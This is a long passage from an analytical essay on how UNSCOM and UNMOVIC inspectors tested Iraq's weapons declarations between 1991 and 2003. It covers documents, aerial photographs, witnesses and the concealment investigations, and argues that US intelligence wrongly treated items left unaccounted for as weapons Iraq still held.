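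At Iraq's request, international experts reviewed the declaration again in Baghdad that month, focusing on weapons, agents and growth media. They could not verify the production, filling, losses or destruction of any agent, or any part of Iraq's account of its growth media. Knowing how many weapons Iraq had destroyed would not have solved the problem, because UNSCOM did not know how many Iraq had filled.

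Even a complete accounting of agent and growth media would have been less reassuring than a complete accounting of missiles. A state that has given up all its missiles and engines has to build or buy more, but a state that keeps one vial of bacteria can grow more from it. Iraq said it had opened 13 of its 103 imported vials of bacteria, and it gave inspectors the other 90 unopened. UNMOVIC considered it virtually impossible to account for everything grown from the opened vials, because Iraq could have distributed cultures throughout the country.

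## Documents, interviews and aerial photographs as tests of Iraq's account

To test the account behind Iraq's figures, UNSCOM looked for evidence other than what Iraqi officials had prepared for it. It sought papers the officials had written for their own use, aerial photographs from 1991, and the recollections of people who had moved or hidden weapons.

### The papers from the chicken farm

Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan on 8 August 1995. On 20 August, as inspectors were preparing to leave Iraq, officials led them to a chicken farm that supposedly belonged to his family. The IAEA reported that the farm buildings held more than a hundred metal trunks and boxes of papers on every category of weapon. Iraq said Kamel had been pursuing the weapons on his own initiative.

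The cache held hundreds of thousands of pages, according to *Iraq*, the Arms Control Association's chronology of the inspections. Inspectors learned from the papers, and from what Iraq then admitted, that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons, made more chemical weapons than it had declared, and started a crash programme in 1990 to acquire a nuclear weapon within a year. The cache also showed that Iraq had carefully edited the biological research papers it gave UNSCOM in 1991. A report from Al Atheer, a nuclear weapons site, described how staff had carried out April 1991 orders to remove evidence, send documents away, alter the buildings, invent cover stories and hold mock inspections.

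UNSCOM did not believe it had received everything. Aerial photographs showed that several shipping containers had left the farm shortly before the handover. The farm's manager told inspectors that the Special Security Organization, one of Iraq's main security agencies, had taken over the farm about ten days before the inspectors saw it. According to the report that Türk and van Walsum forwarded, the cache contained nothing from the armed forces or the Ministry of Defence, and nothing on the production techniques Iraq had mastered. UNSCOM concluded that someone had sorted the papers before the handover.

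The lack of military papers could have an innocent explanation, since Kamel had run the weapons industry and might never have held the army's files. The lack of anything on production techniques is harder to explain, because the archive came from that industry. But the military papers could have been more useful for the material balance. After the Gulf War, Iraq's presidency had collected reports from the armed forces on the weapons they still had. UNSCOM could have used those reports to set an opening balance for 1991 without having to subtract wartime use from earlier totals.

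### What Hussein Kamel told the inspectors

Ekéus and two colleagues questioned Kamel in Amman for about three hours on the evening of 22 August. UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File* (1995) records his answers. "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed," he said, and he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. He said that no missiles were left, but that Iraq had kept blueprints and production moulds. He also said the Special Guards, who protected the president, were hiding two Russian launchers in the same place as computer disks on the nuclear programme. When asked why Iraq would keep launchers without missiles, he said it was the first step towards resuming production.

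Kamel had broken with the government and said he would work against it, so he had little reason to protect it by claiming the weapons were gone. The rest of what he said was damaging to Iraq. But he had run the programmes and wanted to distance himself from their misuse. He said he did not remember Iraq resuming chemical weapons production before the Gulf War, although Iraq later declared it had made VX in 1990.

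He also could not vouch for everything he described. He had ordered the chemical weapons destroyed, but another organisation held the launchers, and he did not know exactly where they were. His information about the launchers may have been wrong or out of date, because two years later UNSCOM identified the remains of all ten imported combat launchers.

Ekéus later told the BBC that he did not believe Kamel's claim that Iraq had destroyed everything, and he pointed out that Iraq had never proved it. The public did not learn of the claim until *Newsweek* reported it in early 2003, according to FAIR's *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed*. Until then, Kamel was known mainly for exposing Iraq's deceptions. His testimony could not replace physical evidence, but it was relevant to whether stocks remained. People who cited him only for the deceptions gave a misleading account of his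 testimony.

### The Air Force document

The document on chemical bombs that inspectors found and lost in July 1998 came from Iraqi Air Force headquarters. Iraq had long denied having any such papers. Without the document, UNSCOM had to rely on figures that team members had written down. In Iraq Television Network's *Aziz-Butler 3 August Talks* (1998), Butler asked Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz to return the document or an authentic copy that night so that Butler's experts could study it before the next day's session.

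Iraq handed over a copy only years later, to UNMOVIC. The copy indicated that the air force had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but Iraq had declared 19,500. The difference of 6,500 was close to UNSCOM's estimate of 6,000, so the inspectors' notes had been broadly accurate.

The document was unusually good evidence because Iraq had apparently written it for its own use in the 1980s, before anyone was inspecting its weapons, when officials had no reason to make the figures suit UNSCOM. It could still be incomplete.

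Some readers of the document inferred that Iraq might still have the missing bombs. The Washington Institute's *Uncovering Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1998), a report on a forum held after the UNSCOM inspector Scott Ritter resigned, argued that several thousand bombs and 700 tons of agent "may well still be" in Iraq's possession. That would require Iraq to have filled the extra bombs, kept them through the Gulf War and left them out of the secret destruction. The document was not evidence for any of these steps.

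### Photographs of the destruction sites

Aerial photographs let UNSCOM check whether Iraq had destroyed or moved weapons when and where it said it had. UNSCOM had no reconnaissance aircraft in July 1991. The United States lent it a U-2 from August, so the July photographs presumably came from a government. UNSCOM's briefings, published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), and its report of January 1999 describe these cases:

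| Site | What Iraq declared about 1991 | What the photographs showed |
|---|---|---|
| Nibai | 15 special warheads arrived at 10 p.m. on 8 July, and Iraq destroyed them on 9 July | No warheads and no destruction on 9 July |
| Tigris Canal | 15 biological warheads left their hiding place on 7 July | They had left about ten days earlier |
| Falujah | Iraq dug up 10 chemical warheads and had them at Nibai by 4 a.m. on 10 July | No sign of digging on 11 July |
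| Taji | Iraq dug up 30 conventional warheads and destroyed them by 17 July | Indirect support for this, but digging continued after 12 August and items left the site |
| Bismayah | Iraq destroyed missile launchers in July | No destruction there in July |
| Al Alam | Ten vehicles brought missile components in July | More than 100 vehicles |

Iraq had supported its claim about Nibai with a document. The photograph shows why UNSCOM could not simply accept the Iraqi records it kept asking for, though it does not prove that the document was forged. The document could have been a genuine order that nobody carried out on time. It is also hard to reconcile with Iraq's statement that the destruction was "entirely unrecorded".

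Iraq also said it had destroyed 15 biological warheads simultaneously, but UNSCOM and outside experts concluded from physical evidence at the site that it had not. These were almost certainly the 15 warheads in the Nibai photograph case. The briefing calls the Nibai warheads only "special", but UNSCOM's report lists Nibai as a place where Iraq said it had destroyed biological warheads. The dates also fit, since Iraq said 15 biological warheads left the Tigris Canal for decontamination the day before 15 special warheads reached Nibai.

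If they were the same warheads, two independent kinds of evidence contradicted Iraq's account. The photograph showed that Iraq had not destroyed them at the declared place on the declared day, and the remains showed that it had not destroyed them all at once. Neither could show where the warheads had been in the meantime.

UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had kept some biological warheads beyond July 1991. That is plausible, but showing that Iraq destroyed the warheads at different times is not enough to prove it. The photographs of the Tigris Canal suggest that the warheads left their hiding place in late June, so Iraq might have destroyed some earlier than it said. If Iraq kept some beyond July, it could have kept them for days or for years.

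At Bismayah, Iraqi officials took UNSCOM inspectors to the spots where they said Iraq had destroyed the launchers, and the inspectors marked the spots with crosses large enough to see from the air. UNSCOM then compared new aerial photographs with those from July 1991 and found that no destruction had taken place there at that time. It presented this finding in July 1997, and the next month Iraq changed the date it gave for the destruction to October 1991.

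Iraq never explained the other 90 or so vehicles at Al Alam, but nobody could tell from aerial photography what they had carried or whether they had anything to do with the missile components.

### Witnesses and changing stories

UNSCOM believed that Iraq had coached its witnesses about the launchers for six years, so their agreement on the July date was no evidence that it was true. Inspectors could still check the date against a photograph from 1991, which coaching could not change.

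Witnesses were more useful when they described something Iraq had not declared. Izzadine al-Majid, a major in the Special Republican Guard, told UNSCOM that in July 1991 his superiors had ordered him to take in missile production equipment and components diverted from the secret destruction. He hid them at a villa in Abu Ghraib until the Guard collected them in March 1992. Other participants confirmed the operation. Iraq later said it had sent ten trailers of components to the Al Alam area, blown up the contents of nine and diverted the tenth to a farm near Baghdad.

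UNSCOM found interviews with people who had taken part in such operations useful even when Iraq had coached them heavily. But an interviewer who reveals the evidence also tells the other side what its next story has to fit. The UNSCOM briefing on missiles published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies gives an example from a pit at Nibai called P3, which Iraq had not declared as a destruction site for special warheads:

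- In August 1997, inspectors found a few pieces of special warheads there. Iraq said that a farmer had dug them up elsewhere, carried them a kilometre and buried them two metres deep.
- In February 1998, Iraq admitted that P3 was a separate destruction site.
- In March 1998, Iraq declared that it had destroyed ten chemical warheads there. By June, inspectors had found the remains of 15 special warheads, which were probably biological.

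Iraq complained that UNSCOM kept evidence from it. Three senior Iraqi officials argued in *Presentation of the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq* (Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi, 1998) that a joint programme agreed in June 1996 required the two sides to share information. They said that Iraqi experts had quickly resolved UNSCOM's concerns whenever it had shared its evidence.

This objection was reasonable, because an innocent state cannot answer an accusation without knowing what it is. But UNSCOM also had a reason to ask for Iraq's account before showing the photographs. If UNSCOM had shown the Bismayah photographs first, Iraq could have said October from the beginning, and UNSCOM would not have learned that Iraq was willing to lie about the date. When Iraq moved the date to October, the new date fitted the photographs, but UNSCOM still had to check it.

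### From looking for weapons to looking for the people hiding them

After Kamel's defection, UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq hid things. Its inspectors could not search the whole country, but they reasoned that anyone hiding missiles or documents would need trucks, secure communications and reliable guards. If UNSCOM could identify the organisations involved, it might learn what they were hiding and where.

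UNSCOM came to suspect four organisations:

- **The Military Industrial Commission**, which ran the weapons industry, provided technical knowledge. Iraq acknowledged its involvement.
- **The Mukhabarat**, the intelligence service, had used front companies to buy equipment abroad in the 1980s. UNSCOM found direct evidence of its involvement when it discovered Iraq importing missile gyroscopes in 1995.
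- **The Special Republican Guard** transported and guarded hidden items. Photographs from 1991 showed its vehicles moving nuclear equipment.
- **The Special Security Organization** appeared to direct the effort.

UNSCOM created a special unit for this work. In 1996 and 1997 its inspectors tried to enter sites belonging to these organisations while photographers watched from the air for reactions elsewhere. During standoffs in June 1996, U-2 pictures showed vehicles moving at Special Security and Special Republican Guard sites next to presidential areas, and UNSCOM saw similar convoys in 1997. When inspectors got in, they regularly found missing files, emptied rooms and computers with their data deleted.

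The investigation produced some evidence of deception. In March 1998, inspectors found papers from 1993 on removing and safeguarding missile documents. UNSCOM thought these contradicted Iraq's claim that it had ended organised concealment in 1991 and that Kamel alone had continued it. But UNSCOM found no hidden missiles or stocks of agent. Iraq's three officials told Council members that UNSCOM had suspected Iraq of hiding up to 25 operational missiles and perhaps an imported nuclear bomb. They added that the IAEA, acting on information from UNSCOM's unit, had searched farms, a church and a monastery and found nothing.

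A failed search did little to reduce the suspicion. According to the Washington Institute, Iraq changed its hiding arrangements every 30 days, so any delay could make an inspection futile. If so, UNSCOM could expect to find an empty building whether Iraq had moved its weapons the week before or had no weapons at all. The vehicle movements were also ambiguous, because guards moving state secrets or arranging the president's security would have looked much like guards moving missile parts.

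UNSCOM acknowledged in its 1999 report that some friction over these sites was understandable because they were so sensitive. In June 1996 Ekéus agreed with Iraq on how to inspect "sensitive" sites, but Iraq blocked several inspections within weeks. In September 1997 it barred inspectors from sites it called presidential. The dispute brought the United States close to attacking Iraq in February 1998. That month the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, negotiated special procedures for eight presidential sites, and inspectors visited them in March and April without incident. Iraqi officials said the inspectors had taken soil, air and water samples and used ground-penetrating radar, and that Iraq was still waiting for the results.

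### UNSCOM's links with intelligence agencies

UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it depended on governments for information. American analysts examined the U-2 photographs, and Ritter and some other inspectors also took them to Israel for analysis with UNSCOM's authority. Iraq protested, but the Washington Institute's report defended the arrangement, saying that inspectors had followed the chairman's instructions in handling the material.

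In January 1999, press reports alleged that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence for its own purposes. One report said that American intelligence engineers working as UN technicians had installed equipment to spy on Iraqi sites, and that Butler had not known. Butler denied that foreign agencies had exploited UNSCOM. The allegations came shortly after the American and British air strikes, and that month the Security Council ordered a review of its policy on Iraq.

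The allegations affect how to interpret Iraq's behaviour at sensitive sites, but not the reliability of the photographs of Bismayah or the papers from the farm. The organisations UNSCOM suspected of hiding weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so investigating their vehicles, radios and procedures could help a foreign government find him. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct these inspections even if it had no weapons. The Project on Defense Alternatives, an American think tank, argued that reports of leaks to foreign intelligence agencies had deepened Iraq's distrust and reduced its incentive to cooperate.

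### Did the lies mean that Iraq had kept weapons?

UNSCOM proved that Iraq had lied about the destruction. Many people then inferred that Iraq had kept weapons. The Washington Institute's report, for example, estimated that Iraq was hiding five to twelve operational missiles.

The best argument for this inference was that lying hurt Iraq. Sanctions were to remain until Iraq satisfied the Security Council, so a state that had destroyed everything should have wanted to prove it. Aziz told Butler that each extra day of inspections meant suffering for the Iraqi people. It was hard to see why a disarmed state would defend a false date for six years.

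A lie is weaker evidence of hidden weapons if a disarmed state would also be likely to tell it. Suppose an inspector initially thinks a state is equally likely to have kept weapons or destroyed them all, and a state with hidden weapons would tell a particular lie nine times in ten. If a disarmed state would tell it only one time in ten, hearing the lie should raise the inspector's estimate that weapons remain from 50 to 90 per cent. If a disarmed state would tell it six times in ten to protect other secrets, the estimate should rise only to 60 per cent. Further lies to protect the same secrets would add little evidence of weapons.

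Many of Iraq's early lies protected another secret, its biological weapons programme. Iraqi officials told Council members in June 1998 that Iraq had passed off its biological warheads and bombs as chemical ones in 1992. While Iraq denied having a biological programme, it could not truthfully describe how it had hidden, decontaminated and destroyed those weapons. This does not explain why Iraq was still giving false accounts in 1997 and 1998, after it had admitted to the programme.

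Those later lies could have protected people and organisations. UNSCOM had physical evidence that the Special Republican Guard took part in the secret destruction, a role Iraq played down. Iraq may also have wanted to protect its ability to resume making missiles, as Kamel suggested. The false July date for the launchers' destruction also helped Iraq by placing it before resolution 707, which ordered Iraq to stop destroying such items. Bad memory could explain some errors, though not the coached ones. After the invasion, investigators also considered whether Iraq had wanted Iran to think it was still armed.

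Iraq's incentive to tell the truth was also weaker than it seemed. In 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said the United States opposed lifting sanctions automatically once Iraq had disarmed. Iraqi leaders could reasonably conclude that a full confession would expose them to more blame without ending the sanctions. But her statement does not explain the lies they told before 1997.

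Aziz gave Butler a simpler account. He said that the ceasefire had been unstable in the spring of 1991 and that President Bush was threatening to resume the war, so Iraq had kept some weapons for its defence. By July, he said, the ceasefire was secure and Iraq destroyed the weapons. This could explain why Iraq kept missiles from April to July, but not why it kept launchers until October or hid engine components until 1992. When UNSCOM asked in September 1997 why Iraq had needed the weapons it kept, Aziz ordered his experts, in front of Butler, not to discuss it.

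The cases that UNSCOM managed to check support a more limited inference, that when Iraq gave a false account it had kept something for longer than it admitted or had concealed how it disposed of it. Iraq did destroy the launchers, but about three months later than it claimed. Its false account of Al Alam concealed equipment that it had kept for months. Iraq also gave false accounts of when it had destroyed its special warheads and where it had hidden them, yet UNSCOM found the remains of nearly all the declared ones.

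These cases are not a representative sample, though, because UNSCOM could show that a lie had concealed real destruction only where it found remains, and weapons that Iraq still had would have left none. UNSCOM wrote in 1999 that it still did not know the "precise meaning or significance" of Iraq's false information. Ritter, who had led many of the searches for hidden weapons, said in June 1999 that Iraq no longer had any meaningful capability.

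## How inspectors stated what they could not resolve, 1998 to 2003

By 1998 UNSCOM could name dozens of items it had been unable to account for, from thousands of melted rockets to a stolen trailer. That June it gave the Security Council, and then Iraq, a shorter list of "priority issues". Over the next five years, inspectors and diplomats tried other ways of telling the Council how much was still uncertain and how much it mattered. By the time of the invasion, American officials were describing some of the same gaps as weapons Iraq possessed.

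### UNSCOM's priority issues

UNSCOM drew up its list by concentrating on weapons it could not account for. It set aside Iraq's research and the full extent of its production capacity, because it understood that the Council wanted to focus on the most important requirements. The report that Türk and van Walsum forwarded gives the list as it stood in January 1999:

- For missiles, UNSCOM wanted Iraq to account for its special warheads, about 50 conventional warheads, more than 500 tonnes of propellant, seven missiles made in Iraq, and the main parts for making more.
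- For chemical weapons, it wanted an explanation of the 6,000-bomb discrepancy, the 550 mustard shells, about 500 R-400 bombs, the VX programme and some production equipment.
- For biological weapons, it wanted a complete and verifiable account of the whole programme.

The production equipment was hard to account for because Iraq had kept moving it. Before UNSCOM arrived in 1991, Iraq took 197 pieces of glass equipment out of its main chemical weapons plant and moved them around Baghdad in 20 shipping containers until 1996. In 1997 UNSCOM supervised the destruction of equipment from two of the containers. It then asked Iraq to explain the movements, so that it could be sure nothing else from the plant was missing.

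If Iraq could explain the priority issues, UNSCOM expected to conclude more easily that the gaps it had left off the list were less important. Otherwise, it expected those gaps to have "more ominous explanations". UNSCOM had already ranked missile equipment this way, treating guidance instruments and fuelling vehicles as secondary if it had a solid account of the missiles, launchers, warheads and propellant.

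UNSCOM also warned the Council that resolving every priority issue on the list would not amount to a full accounting. It considered those issues the minimum for an acceptable material balance.

This reasoning works only if Iraq could provide the answers. If the records no longer existed, Iraq would fail the test whether or not it was hiding weapons. Conetta (2003), in *Disarming Iraq*, called it a "fragile assumption" that Iraq could produce a complete and well-documented account if it wanted to. He noted that the Pentagon had chronic problems with its own accounts in peacetime, and Iraq had been through a decade of war. UNSCOM had some basis for the assumption, because Iraq had more than once produced documents after claiming they did not exist. But this showed only that some records had survived, and UNSCOM could not know whether the ones it still wanted had.

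The list was least useful for biological weapons, because UNSCOM named the entire programme as a single priority and gave Iraq no indication of which questions to answer first.

### Three degrees of confidence

In its January 1999 report UNSCOM also graded its confidence in its chemical weapons accounting, according to how Iraq said it had disposed of the items. Conetta quotes the grades:

| What happened to the items, according to Iraq | UNSCOM's confidence | What UNSCOM accepted | What it left open |
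|---|---|---|---|
| Presented to inspectors | "High" | 56,000 munitions, 411 tonnes of agent, 2,810 tonnes of key ingredients, 553 pieces of equipment | – |
| Destroyed in the Gulf War | "A certain degree" | 34,000 munitions, 823 tonnes of key ingredients | 2,000 empty and 550 filled munitions |
| Secretly destroyed by Iraq | "A lesser degree" | 13,660 munitions, about 200 tonnes of key ingredients | 15,900 empty and 100 filled munitions, the VX, 50 tonnes of a VX ingredient |

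The grades showed that most of the doubt came from the secret destruction. They also separated empty munitions from filled ones. Of the 18,550 munitions that UNSCOM could not resolve, only 650 were filled.

However, UNSCOM was rating how well it had accounted for Iraq's weapons, not how likely Iraq was to have kept some. Poor evidence that Iraq had melted 15,000 empty rockets did not mean that Iraq probably still had them.

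UNSCOM's top grade, "high", was also less reliable than it looked. The 56,000 munitions in it included the 15,616 converted artillery shells. Inspectors had never seen most of these shells, so UNSCOM was relying mainly on Iraqi documents for almost a quarter of the category. The Gulf War figures do not quite add up either. Iraq declared 41,998 munitions destroyed in the war. UNSCOM accepted 34,000 and left 2,550 unresolved, so about 5,400 are in neither group.

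A more serious limitation was that UNSCOM graded only what Iraq had declared, so none of the three grades covers the 6,000 bombs in the air force document. If those bombs existed, they would have been a larger problem than all the filled munitions in the table's last column.

### The Amorim panel

When UNSCOM finished this report, it had no inspectors in Iraq and little prospect of sending any. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reported that China, France and Russia were sympathetic to Iraq's position and that Russia wanted to abolish UNSCOM. On 30 January 1999 the Security Council set up three panels to look for a way forward, all led by Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador. One dealt with disarmament, and its 20 members included officials from UNSCOM and the IAEA.

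The UN Security Council asked a panel to assess the existing information on Iraq's disarmament and recommend how to restore an effective inspection system. The panel's report, in the Council's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels established* (1999), concluded that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated", although important elements remained unresolved. It also mentioned a possible "point of impasse", since UNSCOM's investigations seemed to have produced less and less in the preceding years.

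The panel did not say how much "the bulk" was. By UNSCOM's figures, inspectors had accepted Iraq's account of about 103,700, or 81 per cent, of the 127,941 chemical and biological munitions it declared having in January 1991. The panel gave a lower total of over 88,000, which matches UNSCOM's figure without the converted artillery shells. The panel did no investigating of its own and relied largely on briefings and reports from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so its conclusion did not independently confirm the inspectors' results.

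The panel quoted an earlier statement by inspectors that "some uncertainty is inevitable" when they try to prove the absence of things that are easy to hide. How much uncertainty to accept was "a policy judgement", so inspectors could describe what they did not know, but governments had to decide whether to accept it. The panel added that UNSCOM and the IAEA both assumed that complete verification might be unattainable.

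The two organisations nevertheless described their results very differently. The IAEA reported that it had a "technically coherent picture" of the nuclear programme and that nothing indicated Iraq still had nuclear weapons or any meaningful amount of the material to make them. It still had questions, including some about missing technical documents and foreign help, but did not think they prevented it from moving on to long-term monitoring. UNSCOM emphasised what Iraq had failed to prove. The difference was partly in the evidence, because the IAEA had removed all the weapon-usable nuclear material from Iraq by February 1994, whereas UNSCOM was still unsure how much biological agent Iraq had ever made. It was also partly in the choice of words, since UNSCOM could truthfully have reported that it had found no hidden stocks of missiles or agent, and the IAEA that Iraq had not fully documented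 its programme.

Under resolution 687, the ban on Iraqi exports would end only when the Security Council agreed that Iraq had done everything required of it, so it mattered how certain the Council had to be. In personal remarks to the Council, included in *Note by the President of the Security Council*, Amorim (1999) said it might never be possible to be 100 per cent certain that Iraq had done so. He suggested that another paragraph of the resolution gave the Council enough flexibility to settle for an "acceptable level of assurance" and improve living conditions in Iraq.

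The panel's members disagreed about the remaining issues and how relevant they were. They proposed to deal with the issues as part of long-term monitoring and did not try to agree on a list. Amorim thought the attempt would have been very difficult and of little use.

UNSCOM had used one set of inspections to look for old weapons and another to monitor factories and other sites, to make sure that Iraq did not start making weapons again. It had designed the monitoring on the assumption that Iraq would first disclose everything and that all the banned weapons would be gone, so the monitoring teams were not set up to look for hidden weapons. The IAEA had used essentially the same methods for both jobs.

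The panel wanted a "reinforced" system that combined them. Inspectors would assume that Iraq had the expertise to exploit any banned material it might have kept, and they would retain the right to investigate any part of the old programmes. The system would have more inspectors, more frequent and intrusive visits, and regular inspections of military sites. Inspectors would also identify "critical milestones", steps at which they could detect that Iraq was restarting a programme. The more questions Iraq left unanswered, the more intrusive the monitoring would have to be.

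Under this plan, inspectors could reduce the danger from a missing item without finding it. If Iraq had hidden missiles, for example, it would need to maintain them and train crews, which would be difficult under constant inspection. Conetta argued similarly in 2003 that inspections and aerial surveillance had prevented Iraq from testing banned weapons or training with them. The argument is weaker for biological agents, which the panel acknowledged Iraq could produce quickly with simple equipment, and for filled shells, which can sit in a bunker until an army needs them.

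The plan also depended on Iraq's consent. The panel wrote that without this consent even the best system would exist only on paper, and left the Council to work out how to obtain it. Iraq had given the panel documents but maintained that the panels did not concern Iraq.

### What resolution 1284 took from the panel

The Council took almost nine months to act. On 17 December 1999 it adopted resolution 1284 by 11 votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining (United Nations, 1999). The resolution replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which inherited UNSCOM's archives. Following the panel's main recommendation, it told UNMOVIC to run a reinforced monitoring system and address unresolved disarmament issues. The Council also said it intended to suspend and later lift sanctions on certain conditions, including reports from the inspectors on Iraq's cooperation.

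The panel had avoided listing the remaining issues, but the Council's resolution required UNMOVIC to identify "key remaining disarmament tasks". It also required that what Iraq had to do for each task be "clearly defined and precise". UNMOVIC believed this was meant to protect Iraq from "moving of the goalposts", with inspectors asking for more evidence each time Iraq supplied what they had requested. Iraq had often accused UNSCOM of this. But Iraq did not let inspectors return for almost three years, and UNMOVIC began work there only on 27 November 2002.

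### UNMOVIC's 29 clusters

UNMOVIC compiled its list from UNSCOM's 1999 report, the panel's report and its own archive, together with newer information from suppliers, inspections and intelligence agencies. Its database held about a million entries. Iraq submitted a declaration of more than 12,000 pages in December 2002, but UNMOVIC (2003) found little significant new information in the part about banned weapons.

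The staff first wrote an internal document covering about 100 issues. They then combined these into 29 "clusters", five on missiles, six on munitions and other means of delivery, seven on chemical agents and equipment, and eleven on biological weapons. UNMOVIC completed this version on 6 March 2003. Each entry has four parts, as in the one on large aerial bombs:

| Part of the entry | What UNMOVIC wrote about aerial bombs |
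|---|---|
| Introduction | Bombs can spread large quantities of agent. They work well for most chemical agents, but a bomb holding one large mass of biological agent spreads it inefficiently. |
| Background | Iraq made or bought over 30,000 bombs for chemical or biological use between 1983 and 1990. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 2,000 filled and some 10,000 empty ones, and of about 100 pieces of production equipment. It could not fully verify that Iraq had secretly destroyed about 2,000 empty bombs or lost about 450 mustard bombs in a fire. Iraq had documents for some of its account, but the air force document contradicted part of it. |
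| Assessment | UNMOVIC could not verify Iraq's account. The air force document implied that Iraq had used 6,526 fewer chemical bombs against Iran than it declared. Iraq said an officer had compiled the document in 1995 without figures from three air bases, which had lost their records in 1991. UNMOVIC was reviewing this explanation. Iraq's decisions about biological bombs also did not fit the test results it had declared. The known bombs and their moulds were gone by 1998, but Iraq could make more. |
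| Actions Iraq could take | Hand over any remaining bombs or provide verifiable evidence of their destruction. Provide credible evidence of imports, production and use. Explain the decisions about testing and using biological bombs. Give the name and present location of the officer who produced the air force document. |

If Iraq's explanation is true, the air force document is weaker evidence, because an officer compiled it in 1995 rather than during the war. A summary written years after the events, while UNSCOM was at work, could easily omit whole bases. But Iraq had a motive to give this explanation, and it had refused to return the document in 1998. An interview with the officer might have settled which bases he had covered.

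UNMOVIC's request for his name was therefore useful, and Iraq could presumably meet it. But Iraq could not necessarily supply the requested evidence of imports, production and use, because the records might not exist. UNMOVIC acknowledged this problem in general terms, writing that it could usually describe an issue precisely but often found it hard to list every way Iraq might resolve it. Where Iraq could not resolve an issue, UNMOVIC suggested that reinforced monitoring might compensate, an idea that came from the Amorim panel.

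UNMOVIC's assessments are harder to interpret than UNSCOM's grades. In several of them, UNMOVIC wrote that it could not rule something out. For example, it could not "discount the possibility" that some filled R-400 bombs remained in Iraq. An inspector could truthfully write this whether the chance was 2 per cent or 90. The entry on aerial bombs also covers both whether Iraq still had old bombs and whether it could make new ones, and a reader looking for a single verdict could easily confuse the two. UNMOVIC presumed that Iraq had no old bombs left but thought it could make new ones.

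UNMOVIC treated the years from 1998 to 2002 separately because it had no material balance for them. Iraq declared that it had done nothing forbidden in that time, so there were no declared stocks to count, and UNMOVIC had to look for undeclared activity, as UNSCOM had done with the biological programme in 1991.

Several governments told inspectors that Iraq was making biological agent in sets of trucks, and others reported underground factories, including one beneath a Baghdad hospital. Inspectors investigated underground sites they could locate, using ground-penetrating radar and other tools, and found nothing of special interest. UNMOVIC had detected no forbidden chemical or biological activity from those years, but it did not dismiss the reports, since Iraq could have dismantled such facilities before inspectors arrived. It had more success with missiles. Iraq's new Al Samoud 2 had flown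 183 kilometres in testing, beyond the 150-kilometre limit, and Iraq began destroying these missiles under supervision on 1 March 2003.

In its *Draft Work Programme* (2003), UNMOVIC chose the key tasks from its 29 clusters. The programme highlighted a dozen issues, according to the Arms Control Association. Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, had told the Security Council on 7 March that resolving the key tasks would take months, not weeks or years (Blix, in *Weapons Inspectors' Briefing on Iraq, UN Security Council, March 7*). UNMOVIC presented the programme to the Council on 19 March, the day the invasion began.

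### From "unaccounted for" to "has"

American intelligence analysts had already drawn a stronger conclusion from many of the same gaps. In October 2002 they completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, and the CIA published an unclassified version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002).

The paper's wording about missiles varies. In one passage the CIA wrote that gaps in Iraq's accounting "suggest" that Saddam Hussein had a secret force of up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles. In another it wrote that Iraq "still has a small force" of them. UNSCOM could not account for two imported missiles and seven made in Iraq, so even if Iraq had kept all nine, the CIA's upper figure was several times too high. The missing warheads and propellant could have supported a larger force, but only if Iraq had also falsified its firing logs or made more missiles than anyone had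 discovered.

The CIA made a similar leap with chemical weapons. It wrote that the accounting gaps, together with Iraq's production capabilities, "strongly suggest" that Iraq had a stockpile of chemical agent. It estimated the stockpile at probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly as much as 500. But at the beginning of the paper, it stated without qualification that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons".

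To support the claim about chemical weapons, the CIA listed the 550 mustard shells, 15,000 rockets and at least 6,000 bombs. The shells would have held about two tonnes of mustard. The CIA described the rockets as Iraq's preferred means of delivering nerve agent but did not mention that the ones on UNSCOM's list were empty. The CIA also took the air force document as proof that Iraq had overstated its use of bombs, although the document might have been incomplete. To have a stockpile of 100 tons or more, Iraq would have had to keep many filled bombs from the 1980s or make new agent.

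The CIA relied partly on the old gaps, but it also believed that Iraq had resumed production. Some of its evidence for new production was another inference from accounting. Since 1997 Iraq had imported 15 million kilograms of chlorine, which is used to treat water but can also be used to make chemical weapons. Iraq had used 10 million kilograms and still had 5 million in stock, so all the imported chlorine was accounted for. The CIA reasoned that if Iraq had imported more than it needed, it must have diverted some of the chlorine it made at home. But Iraq might equally have ordered too much, or its own plants might have produced less than they could.

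In each case the CIA treated inspectors' inability to verify a quantity as evidence that Iraq was hiding it. Iraq's failure to prove that it had destroyed the 15,000 rockets was a good reason to keep inspecting, but a much weaker reason to believe that it still had them.

UNSCOM's language had made the mistake easier. In 1999 it wrote that Iraq had to account for the missing mustard shells, "which would be ready for combat use". The quoted clause was true only if the shells still existed, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that Iraq still had them. UNSCOM's phrase "more ominous explanations" also encouraged readers to treat one unresolved issue as evidence about others.

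Blix warned the Council about this inference more than once. In his briefing of 27 January 2003, published by the website Al-Bab, he said that the UNSCOM and Amorim reports did not claim that banned weapons remained in Iraq, but did not rule it out. On 5 February the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the Council that Iraq had between 100 and 500 tons of chemical weapons agent. He called this a conservative estimate, though the CIA had qualified it with "probably" and "possibly". Nine days later Blix told the Council that it must not conclude that items existed just because they were unaccounted for, though he again said that it was possible.

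In July 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee concluded that most of the major judgments in the classified estimate either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. The committee also criticized the unclassified paper for omitting caveats. In the classified version, analysts admitted that they had little specific information about Iraq's chemical stockpile before giving the figure of 100 to 500 tons, but the public version gave the figure without that admission.

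## What the Iraq Survey Group found after the invasion

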